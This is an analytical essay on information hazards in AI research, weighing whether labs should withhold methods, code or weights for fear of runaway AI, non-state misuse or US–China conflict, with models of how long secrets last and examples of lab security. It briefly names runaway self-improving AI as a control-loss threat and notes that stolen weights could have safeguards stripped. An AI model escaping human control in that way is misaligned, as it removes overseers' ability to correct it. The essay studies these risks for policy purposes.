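# Information hazards in AI research: runaway AI, catastrophic non-state misuse and US-China conflict as reasons to limit publication

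## What an information hazard is and what AI research can disclose

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The term comes up in artificial intelligence when researchers and companies decide how much of their work to publish. Some withhold research details, meaning the ideas, methods, code, measurements and results behind an AI system, as distinct from the finished model. They fear that AI will improve itself beyond human control, that terrorists or criminals will use it to cause mass harm, or that it will lead the United States and China into conflict or a reckless race. Openness advocates, who hold that AI research and often the models should be public by default, think this secrecy does more harm than good.

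An information hazard is usually defined as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm directly or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. It excludes false information, such as a report that a poisonous drug is safe, even though such a report can kill people.

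The definition also requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The group suggests the term "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm but the possibility seems worth bearing in mind. It advises against calling a whole field, such as biology, an information hazard. By that standard most AI papers are not information hazards, and anyone who wants to withhold one should be able to say who would use it and what harm would follow.

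People sometimes use "information hazard" more narrowly, for information that hurts the person who learns it. Bostrom includes such cases, such as a spoiler that ruins a film, but they are a small part of his list, and Convergence Analysis prefers to call them "knowledge hazards". In AI research, the reader of a paper usually comes to no harm and may well benefit, so the concern is harm to other people.

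### The forms a hazard can take

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads, and four of these forms matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The closest equivalent in AI is the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone who copies the file has the model.

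An idea hazard can be dangerous without such detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An AI counterpart, which can also be conveyed in one sentence, is the idea of letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this approach has led to particularly large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

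Attention hazards can arise even from information that anyone could already look up. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a public warning about one of them shortens the search. Concealment can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Something similar happened in November 2026, when other researchers heard after a workshop at MIT that the AI company Anthropic had an unpublished attack on lattice-based encryption, a method that cryptographers expected to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes the days of speculation that followed about whether AI companies were hiding a discovery that would make modern cryptography useless. The attack turned out to need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe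 contains. Although the rumour was wrong about the danger, it drew the attention of everyone who followed it, well-meaning or not, to AI as a tool for attacking encryption.

A template hazard arises when people copy a working example without having it explained to them. Bostrom has in mind processes and organisational structures that give a firm an advantage and that a competitor can imitate. A lab offers such a template if it lets visitors see how it divides research between staff and AI agents. A chatbot on public sale comes close to being a template too, because competitors can use distillation, which means training their own model on the chatbot's outputs so that it acquires some of the chatbot's abilities. They can do this even if the company that built the chatbot has published nothing about its methods.

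Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger than the risk. Besides keeping the information secret, someone who wants to reduce the risk can put less effort into making the discovery or, if the danger comes from people having only partial information, publish more.

### How labs make a frontier model

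*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, names three main inputs to modern AI: computing power, data and algorithms. The model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training finds good values for the weights.

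Most of the computing power goes into pre-training. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and each time the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples, and rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few companies can pay. The companies that train the most capable models of their time are called frontier labs. Anyone who has the trained weights can run and alter the model, while everyone else has to send questions to the lab's servers and receive answers from them.

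An algorithmic insight is a finding that lets a developer get more capability from the same computing power. Such findings add up quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Insights are also hard to guard because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, while a lab can keep model weights on a few secured servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation.

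The value of an insight depends on who uses it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements from the past decade. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computing power, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. The large exception was the transformer, the network design behind most current models. It was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, and the gap seems to keep growing with scale. This evidence suggests that past progress in algorithms has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than it has helped small ones.

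In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) study 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power and find that technique matters most for small, cheap models. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold. The study shares an author with that of Gundlach and colleagues, and the two are probably compatible despite their apparent differences. Gundlach and colleagues experimented mainly with network design and training procedure, while "technique" in the later study also includes good datasets, fine-tuning and stronger models to learn from, all of which a developer with few chips can use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms may favour large scale only because developers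 kept adding chips and looked for algorithms to match. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find different ones.

### What a lab can disclose, and who can use it

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which is about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, places scientific fields on a spectrum from full publication to non-disclosure. Computer security researchers tend to publish the software flaws they find, at least after warning the vendor, while nuclear and biosecurity researchers are more guarded. An AI lab can decide separately how much to disclose of each thing it knows, and the effect of each decision depends on whether the reader has a few rented chips or is a rival lab with its own data centres.

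The smallest disclosure a lab can make is that something is possible. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, but they withheld the methods. Someone with little computing power can do little with such an announcement beyond trying a publicly available model on the same problem. A rival lab can move people and chips onto the problem with less fear that the search is hopeless.

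A paper can go a step further and disclose the general idea. One example is how to split a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. Influential advice from 2020 put too little into data, and in 2022 researchers corrected it by recommending that both grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction, which fits in a sentence, reduced the computing power needed 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023's large models. At the small scale of the original experiments, the two rules perform about equally well, so a reader with few chips gains almost nothing from the idea and cannot easily check it. A rival lab can benefit from the idea and check it, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that the experiments needed to develop and validate a new algorithm also use computing power.

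The rival can skip many of those experiments with the full method, which includes the network design, the data mix, the training schedule and ideally what failed. Bostrom observes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that copying and implementing an idea still takes time and effort, so the originator keeps an advantage for a while. The reader with few chips can reproduce the method on a small model. If the method concerns fine-tuning or distillation, that reader can also apply it to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

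Publishing code removes much of the remaining delay for a rival lab, because its engineers no longer have to rebuild the method from a description and debug their version. Bostrom expects that if every developer had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. Someone who has neither therefore can't become a frontier developer just by getting the code, but can study it and run it at reduced scale.

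A reader with little computing power gains most from published weights, because the lab has already paid for the training and running a model takes far less hardware than training one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtains the weights could strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. A rival lab gets the model's abilities without doing the research. Weights also reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, but a lab that has only a copy of the current model may still not know how to build the next one. Rivals could also get weights that were never published. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that hacking and insiders could give Chinese companies access to American firms' models, algorithmic secrets and training data.

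Finally, a lab can publish measurements: test scores, forecasts, or the results of experiments on whether a model helps beginners make weapons. These contain no instructions for making a weapon, and for most readers they are a warning. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A reader planning violence could take the same news as a hint about which tool to try, which makes it an attention hazard.

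A rival lab learns from measurements how far ahead or behind it is, which may change how much safety it is willing to give up for speed. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models this trade-off and compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. Measurements can also be disclosed in part. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies.

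### Three concerns and their different recipients

Runaway AI is AI that improves so fast, or acts so independently, that people can no longer control it. In the usual scenario, this happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. The danger could come from any developer capable of starting the process, including one with good intentions. Catastrophic misuse is the use of AI to deliberately kill many people or cause destruction on a similar scale, for instance through a biological weapon or an attack on vital computer systems. The concern here is with non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government, such as a terrorist cell or a criminal gang. The concern about the United States and China is that AI will upset the balance of power between them and lead to war, or that each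 will neglect safety to stay ahead. Each side fears the rival government and the companies whose work that government can use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss the last two dangers together, warning of great-power conflict and of AI hackers and virologists in the hands of rogue actors.

Bostrom's distinction between enemy hazards and development hazards fits these cases fairly well. An enemy hazard is information that strengthens an enemy or potential enemy. A development hazard is harm that can follow from progress in a field, through a severe accident or abuse by many different people, regardless of who is competing with whom. Runaway AI and misuse by non-state actors are development hazards. Chinese acquisition of American research is an enemy hazard from the American perspective, although a race that ended in an accident would be both.

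Who can safely receive a given item depends on which risk is the concern. A terrorist cell cannot do much with a training method that needs a hundred thousand chips, but it could use a set of model weights. A Chinese frontier lab could use either. If an American lab shares an unpublished training method with another American lab under tight security, someone who worries only about terrorists or about China has little reason to object, but someone who worries about runaway AI does, because another developer can then use the method to build a stronger system.

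## How to weigh publishing against withholding

Researchers deciding whether to publish a result need to know more than who could misuse it, because publication may also help people guard against that misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe call the comparison of these two effects the offence-defence balance and split it into factors that a researcher can consider before publishing.

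### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A hostile government may well employ people who can rebuild a model from a paper, but few people outside the AI research community could have come up with the paper's original insight. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. States may be hard to hold back, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power.

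Researchers often also justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this argument out and suggest researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That seems right for setting norms, but it is less convincing for a single lab that cannot stop others, since withholding protects nobody if its competitors are about to publish the same work.

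Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. A working exploit for a software flaw may be all an unskilled hacker needs, but a training method for frontier models is useless without chips and engineers. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too. For instance, they can learn how to evade a detection system by studying its design.

The attackers who gain most from a published result are those who can use it but could not discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It extends to very capable groups when only a handful of scientists could have had the insight, and to less capable ones when the result comes with ready-made code. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security similarly says in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* that one reason to suppress a harmful finding is that it is hard to discover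 but easy to reproduce.

The value of publishing to defenders also depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A paper that warns of a danger adds nothing if everyone already knows of it. Otherwise, much depends on how many more people will look for a defence after reading the paper, and on whether a good defence exists. Sometimes a superficial change removes the weakness, but some weaknesses are fundamental, and some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any protection.

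A defence also has to reach everyone who needs it. A company can repair its website for all users at once, but locks have to be replaced building by building. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, so owners could do little with the warning, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

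### Why software flaws are different

Nearly all these factors favor disclosing software flaws. Once a flaw is disclosed, a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Keeping a flaw secret offers little protection, because flaws are plentiful and usually easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers have a good chance of finding it themselves.

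When security researchers warn a vendor about a flaw, they usually set a deadline after which they will publish it. According to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the deadline is meant to give the vendor enough time to write a patch, but not so much that the vendor puts the work off. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. Critics said that malicious users could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the actual one. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that few would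 want to give up.

Detection is a limited defense. Catching fake voices might require surveillance of calls and a lot of computing power, and would sometimes flag ordinary conversations. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. In tests of Grover, a model built to generate fake news articles, the articles that got past a detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. And if the defender is a large technology company, it may be the party most likely to have discovered the result without a published paper.

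Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their examples mostly involve fake text and speech, so the argument does not automatically apply to AI that finds software flaws, where defenders can still write patches. It applies better to biology, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and a paper on how to make one does little to make vaccination easier.

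Even for software, the case for disclosure has weakened since 2020. Landolt and colleagues name three conditions for disclosure to work: attackers do not yet know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before others rediscover it, and users install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to an exploit. AI agents can now find the same flaw cheaply in many places, and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

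One proposal is to give defenders a new model before everyone else. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the model's public release. In the mathematical model of Landolt and colleagues, this head start works better for defenders than either immediate release or a full embargo. Immediate release gives both sides the same AI, but defenders need more time to benefit because they must test a patch and wait for users to install it. An embargo leaves both sides with the previous generation of AI. The team took its estimates of what each side can do from a panel of language models, so the finding that a head start helps is more credible than the estimate of how much it helps.

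Deliberate misuse is the only one of the three concerns that fits Shevlane and Dafoe's original framework directly. They set aside military instability, which is much of the concern about the United States and China. They suggest extending the framework to accidents, with negligent users in place of attackers. The defence against accidents is often to fix the technology itself, and a researcher can delay publication until the fix is ready. For runaway AI, this would mean publishing a powerful training method only together with a way to control the systems it produces, if one has been found.

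They also advise judging a line of research as a whole. A common objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that nobody could steer the model's text well enough to run a disinformation campaign, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem.

### The benefits of publication

The framework covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a result can do more harm than good to security and still be worth publishing, because publication also contributes to economic growth, scientific progress and public control over research. Critics of secrecy think these benefits are as real as the harms but get less weight because they are harder to list. A harm can usually be described by naming an attacker and a method, while the benefits depend on readers the researcher has never met and uses nobody has thought of yet.

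Bostrom suspects that society invests too little in finding and spreading information, even after allowing for the hazards, and adds that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* summarises a 1989 essay in which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz went further, arguing that the long-term harms of secrecy in technology outweigh its gains, even between adversaries.

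*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sorts the benefits of publishing model weights into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. Most of these benefits also apply to publishing papers and code. On the spread of power, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) warn in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that withholding could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They also point out that people who agree about the dangers may still disagree about whether restriction works, or about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects such systems soon has a reason to practise restraint now, even if today's results are harmless.

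Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether a result is dangerous. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) objects that calling an idea hazardous shields it from criticism, and that cynical people can use the label to gain power. It argues that the label should apply only when there is strong evidence that the idea substantially advances AI capabilities, works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field and has no bearing on safety.

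These tests would prevent much self-important secrecy, but they are too strict as a general rule. Many researchers cannot afford an experiment at scale, and a method could be dangerous in a terrorist's hands without advancing AI. Almost any finding about how models work also has some relevance to safety, so the last test would exempt much of what the labs now withhold.

Researchers can choose when and to whom they release a result, as well as how much of it to release. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that AI researchers have long made such choices for practical and commercial reasons. Many papers already appear without the data or code needed to replicate them easily.

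### How much time withholding buys

Even if the harms look larger than the benefits, a lab that withholds the result will usually only delay its spread, and the length of the delay depends on how many others are close to the same discovery. The following model uses invented numbers for illustration.

A lab has a result that k rivals are also looking for. Each rival rediscovers it at a rate of r per month, which means that a rival working alone would need 1/r months on average. The result also leaks from the lab at a rate of m per month. If these routes are independent, their rates add up, and the chance that the secret survives for t months is e^(−(kr + m)t). The average time until it gets out is then:

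expected secrecy = 1/(kr + m) months

With three rivals who would each need a year on average (r = 1/12), and one leak a year on average (m = 1/12), the rates add up to 4/12 per month, so the secret lasts 3 months on average. With one such rival and no leaks, it lasts 12 months on average. The actual time can vary a lot. In the three-month case, the lab has a 28% chance of losing the secret in the first month.

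Stopping leaks helps most when there are few rivals. Perfect security would extend the three-month secret only to four months, because the three rivals would still be working on the problem. If a lab had one rival and the same leak rate, perfect security would extend the secret from six months to twelve.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the time adversaries take to find a substitute for a withheld AI model, whether they steal it, distil it or wait for a foreign release. The weak point is the assumption that rivals work independently. A new public model or a well-placed rumour could lead them all to the right approach at once, and the secret would not last as long as the formula predicts.

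If a rival rediscovers a withheld method and keeps it secret, the method is still out of terrorists' reach. But once the rival uses it, withholding gives no more time to prevent runaway AI.

The delay is worth little if nobody uses it to prepare, because the same people end up with the same knowledge. Withholding an attack on encryption, for example, helps only if operators use the time to replace the weak scheme. If the time needed to build a defence varies in the same random way as the length of the secrecy, the chance that the defence is ready first is the expected secrecy divided by the sum of the two expected times. If the secrecy lasts three months on average, a defence that takes one month on average has a 75% chance of being ready in time, and one that takes three months has a 50% chance.

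If the defence takes two years, the chance is only 11%. Commey considers this case for a lab that plans to publish after a year, and finds that never publishing would barely improve the odds. A lab's announcement that it will withhold something for a year is therefore a poor guide to how well the public will be protected. It is more informative to ask who is working on a defence and when they expect to finish.

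Withholding can also delay defenders. A well-funded criminal group may be able to steal a model or buy access through a middleman, while the volunteers who maintain widely used software probably cannot. Commey shows that restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. But if attackers would need five years on average to find a substitute and defenders eight months, releasing the model adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability a year later as to the defenders', because most defenders would have had a substitute by then anyway.

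Commey compares four release policies for an AI model, from permanent control to nearly unrestricted weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy is best under some of them. Permanent control is best in 18% of cases, but that share falls to 8% if the analyst narrows the range of assumptions and rises to 32% if the analyst widens it. This kind of comparison is much more useful for working out what to measure than for deciding what to publish.

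### When several teams hold the same result

A rival that rediscovers a result also has to decide whether to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a dangerous result can get published even if everyone means well. Suppose ten teams hold a result that is too dangerous to publish, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it safe. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one team publishes, even though each had a 90% chance of judging correctly.

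In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N for N holders who each misjudge the result with probability p. With fifty teams, it exceeds 99%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise without selfishness or a general bias towards publishing, because the most optimistic holder decides for everyone. Their historical example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Then staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced it together and published it, believing that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

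The figure of 65% assumes that the teams err independently. If all ten used the same evidence and reasoning, it would fall to 10%. AI labs read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so the figure for a given AI result is probably somewhere in between. On the other hand, a lab that expects credit or customers from publishing has a reason to publish that the calculation leaves out.

The opposite error arises when everyone has to agree to publish. If ten co-authors, managers and reviewers can each veto a beneficial paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that somebody blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same problem in reverse, and compare it to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A single cautious team can also keep a beneficial result from everyone if no other team has it. Both errors can occur in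 AI research, because internal review may give many people in a lab a veto, while any of several labs can publish a result they all have.

One remedy is for the holders of the information to compare their reasons, although this may spread the hazard. They could also vote and accept the majority's decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

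Holders who cannot talk to each other can still ask why nobody else has published. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out what happens if everyone does this. With 15 holders who each judge correctly 75% of the time, someone who thinks publication would be good should go ahead only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, someone then publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own first impression, but a beneficial paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would get either kind of paper wrong less than 2% of the time, so the holders have a lot to gain from talking if they can do so safely.

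*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied their contemporaries have mostly done good, and that a rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on leaking them among the people with access. But they reply that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, and that scientists today, who win prizes for being original and first, are less deferential.

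Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a chemist can recommend a promising drug that may have side effects, since later trials will check for them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thinks future AI fits all three categories. The drug example supports his view of AI, because no later trial can stop an AI method once it is public.

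Experiments suggest that people act alone too often, but that fear of blame can restrain them. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with AI researchers, doctors, elected policymakers and others. Participants often took a risky step that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when other people might have known more. They also avoided sole responsibility for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious when only a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high. A handful of frontier labs are in much the same position, so some may be holding back results that they expect to do more good than harm.

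## How long withheld AI research stays secret

A lab that withholds a result, whether for fear of runaway AI, terrorists or China, is counting on nobody else having it for some time. How long that lasts depends on how fast rivals find the result themselves and how fast it leaks, the two rates in the formula above. For AI research, the evidence on both mostly suggests that it lasts months.

### Independent discovery

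In October 2026 two labs made the same discovery on the same day. An internal OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999 that the work needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with the best possible method. OpenAI published the proof on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own refutation hours later. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input, also on 16 October. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) gives these dates, which come from the companies. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the coincidence came as a complete shock to Impagliazzo.

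Three scientists spent the ten days before publication making OpenAI's proof more readable. If OpenAI had decided during those days to keep the refutation secret, Anthropic would still have had it, and it would have stayed hidden from the public only if Anthropic had withheld it too.

Something similar had happened in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic employees then said that their Claude Mythos could also solve it, often by a different route. This is weaker evidence, because the people running Mythos already knew that AI could solve the problem. But it suggests that more than one lab could have found the answer that spring if it had looked.

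Rivals would probably take longer to repeat a typical piece of AI research than these cases suggest. Everyone can read the exact statement of a famous conjecture, and a computer can check a proof within hours. Nobody outside a lab has a precise statement of its next improvement in training, and testing a candidate can take weeks on many chips. There is also a selection effect, because a discovery that one lab has hidden and nobody else has made does not show up in any comparison.

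Rivals can also start looking for a result because they have heard that somebody else found it. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), rumours spread on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved. OpenAI responded by setting its newest model to work on all the open ones, and it had a resolution about 88 hours after the first agents started.

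The rumours were wrong. OpenAI later traced them to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who was working with Buckmaster in his spare time. The two had made a breakthrough on closely related problems on 15 August, but they had not solved a prize problem. Their progress stayed private for a little over two weeks. A garbled report of it was then enough to start a search that succeeded in four days. The search used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, so a reader with a few rented chips could not have done much with the same rumour.

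People disagree about whether anything besides the rumour leaked. OpenAI used the same broad approach as Buckmaster and Alpöge, one that Buckmaster said "almost nobody" was working on. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but OpenAI says it did not access their data. If the rumour was enough, a lab that wants to protect a result has to hide that it has one. It also has to keep its researchers off competitors' tools if the drafts helped. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, mathematicians would likewise have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish if everyone behaved as OpenAI did.

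### How GPT-3 and o1 spread

A large training run is much more expensive to repeat than a proof. The best-documented case is GPT-3, a language model OpenAI made public in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traced how other developers caught up with it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. An equally good model with downloadable weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, and only researchers Meta approved could download it.

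OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper, so these figures show how long it took others to catch up when they knew most of the method. Computing power was the main obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, while Meta spent about $6 million on its replication two years later. Better chips account for much of the difference.

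Cottier also asked what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the earlier work on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as it grows. He estimates that another developer would have taken six months to discover one or the other, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

That is an informed guess, based partly on an estimate in Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than the field expected. Cottier averaged three figures. The average trend in training runs implied that such a model would arrive about two years later than GPT-3 did, a version of the trend that allowed for unusually large runs implied two months later, and an offhand remark by one researcher suggested a year. Because these figures differ so much, the range of two months to two years is more useful than the average.

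The most important thing that others learned from GPT-3 was that it worked. Cottier ranks publicity about its abilities above open-source training tools as a reason why others caught up, and thinks that knowing it existed sped up DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a range of one to 18. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 later added "an organizational push". Most of the excitement came some time after the paper, when people with access to the model posted demonstrations on Twitter. Even if OpenAI had withheld the paper, it could still have revealed that the model worked by letting customers use it.

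Cottier estimates that access to GPT-3's training code would have saved Meta about two weeks and EleutherAI, a weaker rival made up mostly of part-time volunteers, about two months.

OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for about nine, in both cases partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes these delays slowed others significantly but does not say by how much.

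The next large step spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement showed that the idea worked, but OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning from users and said little about the training. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with open weights, four months later. DeepSeek also published its method. The method therefore stayed secret for about four months after the idea became public. The true figure could be somewhat longer, because press reports about OpenAI's project had circulated before the announcement and DeepSeek may have started then.

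### Theft, departing staff and distillation

A withheld result can get out without anyone rediscovering it, for instance when a thief copies a model's weights. The weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in three and a half hours. Running a stolen model is harder than copying it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a configuration for Kimi K3 with 64 or more AI chips, so a small group that stole weights of that size would still have to find the hardware.

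How well a lab can resist theft depends on the thief. RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have a more than 80% chance. The RAND study therefore defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Assumed effort |
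|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

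Level 1 needs only ordinary off-the-shelf protection, while level 5 includes isolating networks and some measures that were not yet feasible in 2024.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at level 3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic's own statements are consistent with the report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. It also quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied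 both companies and considers level 3 far too low to stop China.

If the rating is right, a lab can expect to keep withheld weights from criminal gangs and terrorists for some time, but not from the Chinese government. There is no public evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models, though a competent intelligence service would try to leave no evidence.

Improving security slows AI development. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers, according to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. People who fear runaway AI may welcome the delay, but for those who fear losing to China, it gives up part of the lead that the security is supposed to protect.

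Ideas and methods are more exposed than weights. In autumn 2026, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its employees' messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. In *AI #192*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it the scariest hack of the period. Insiders can take secrets without breaking in. According to a March 2024 US indictment, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI computing systems to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with Chinese start-ups.

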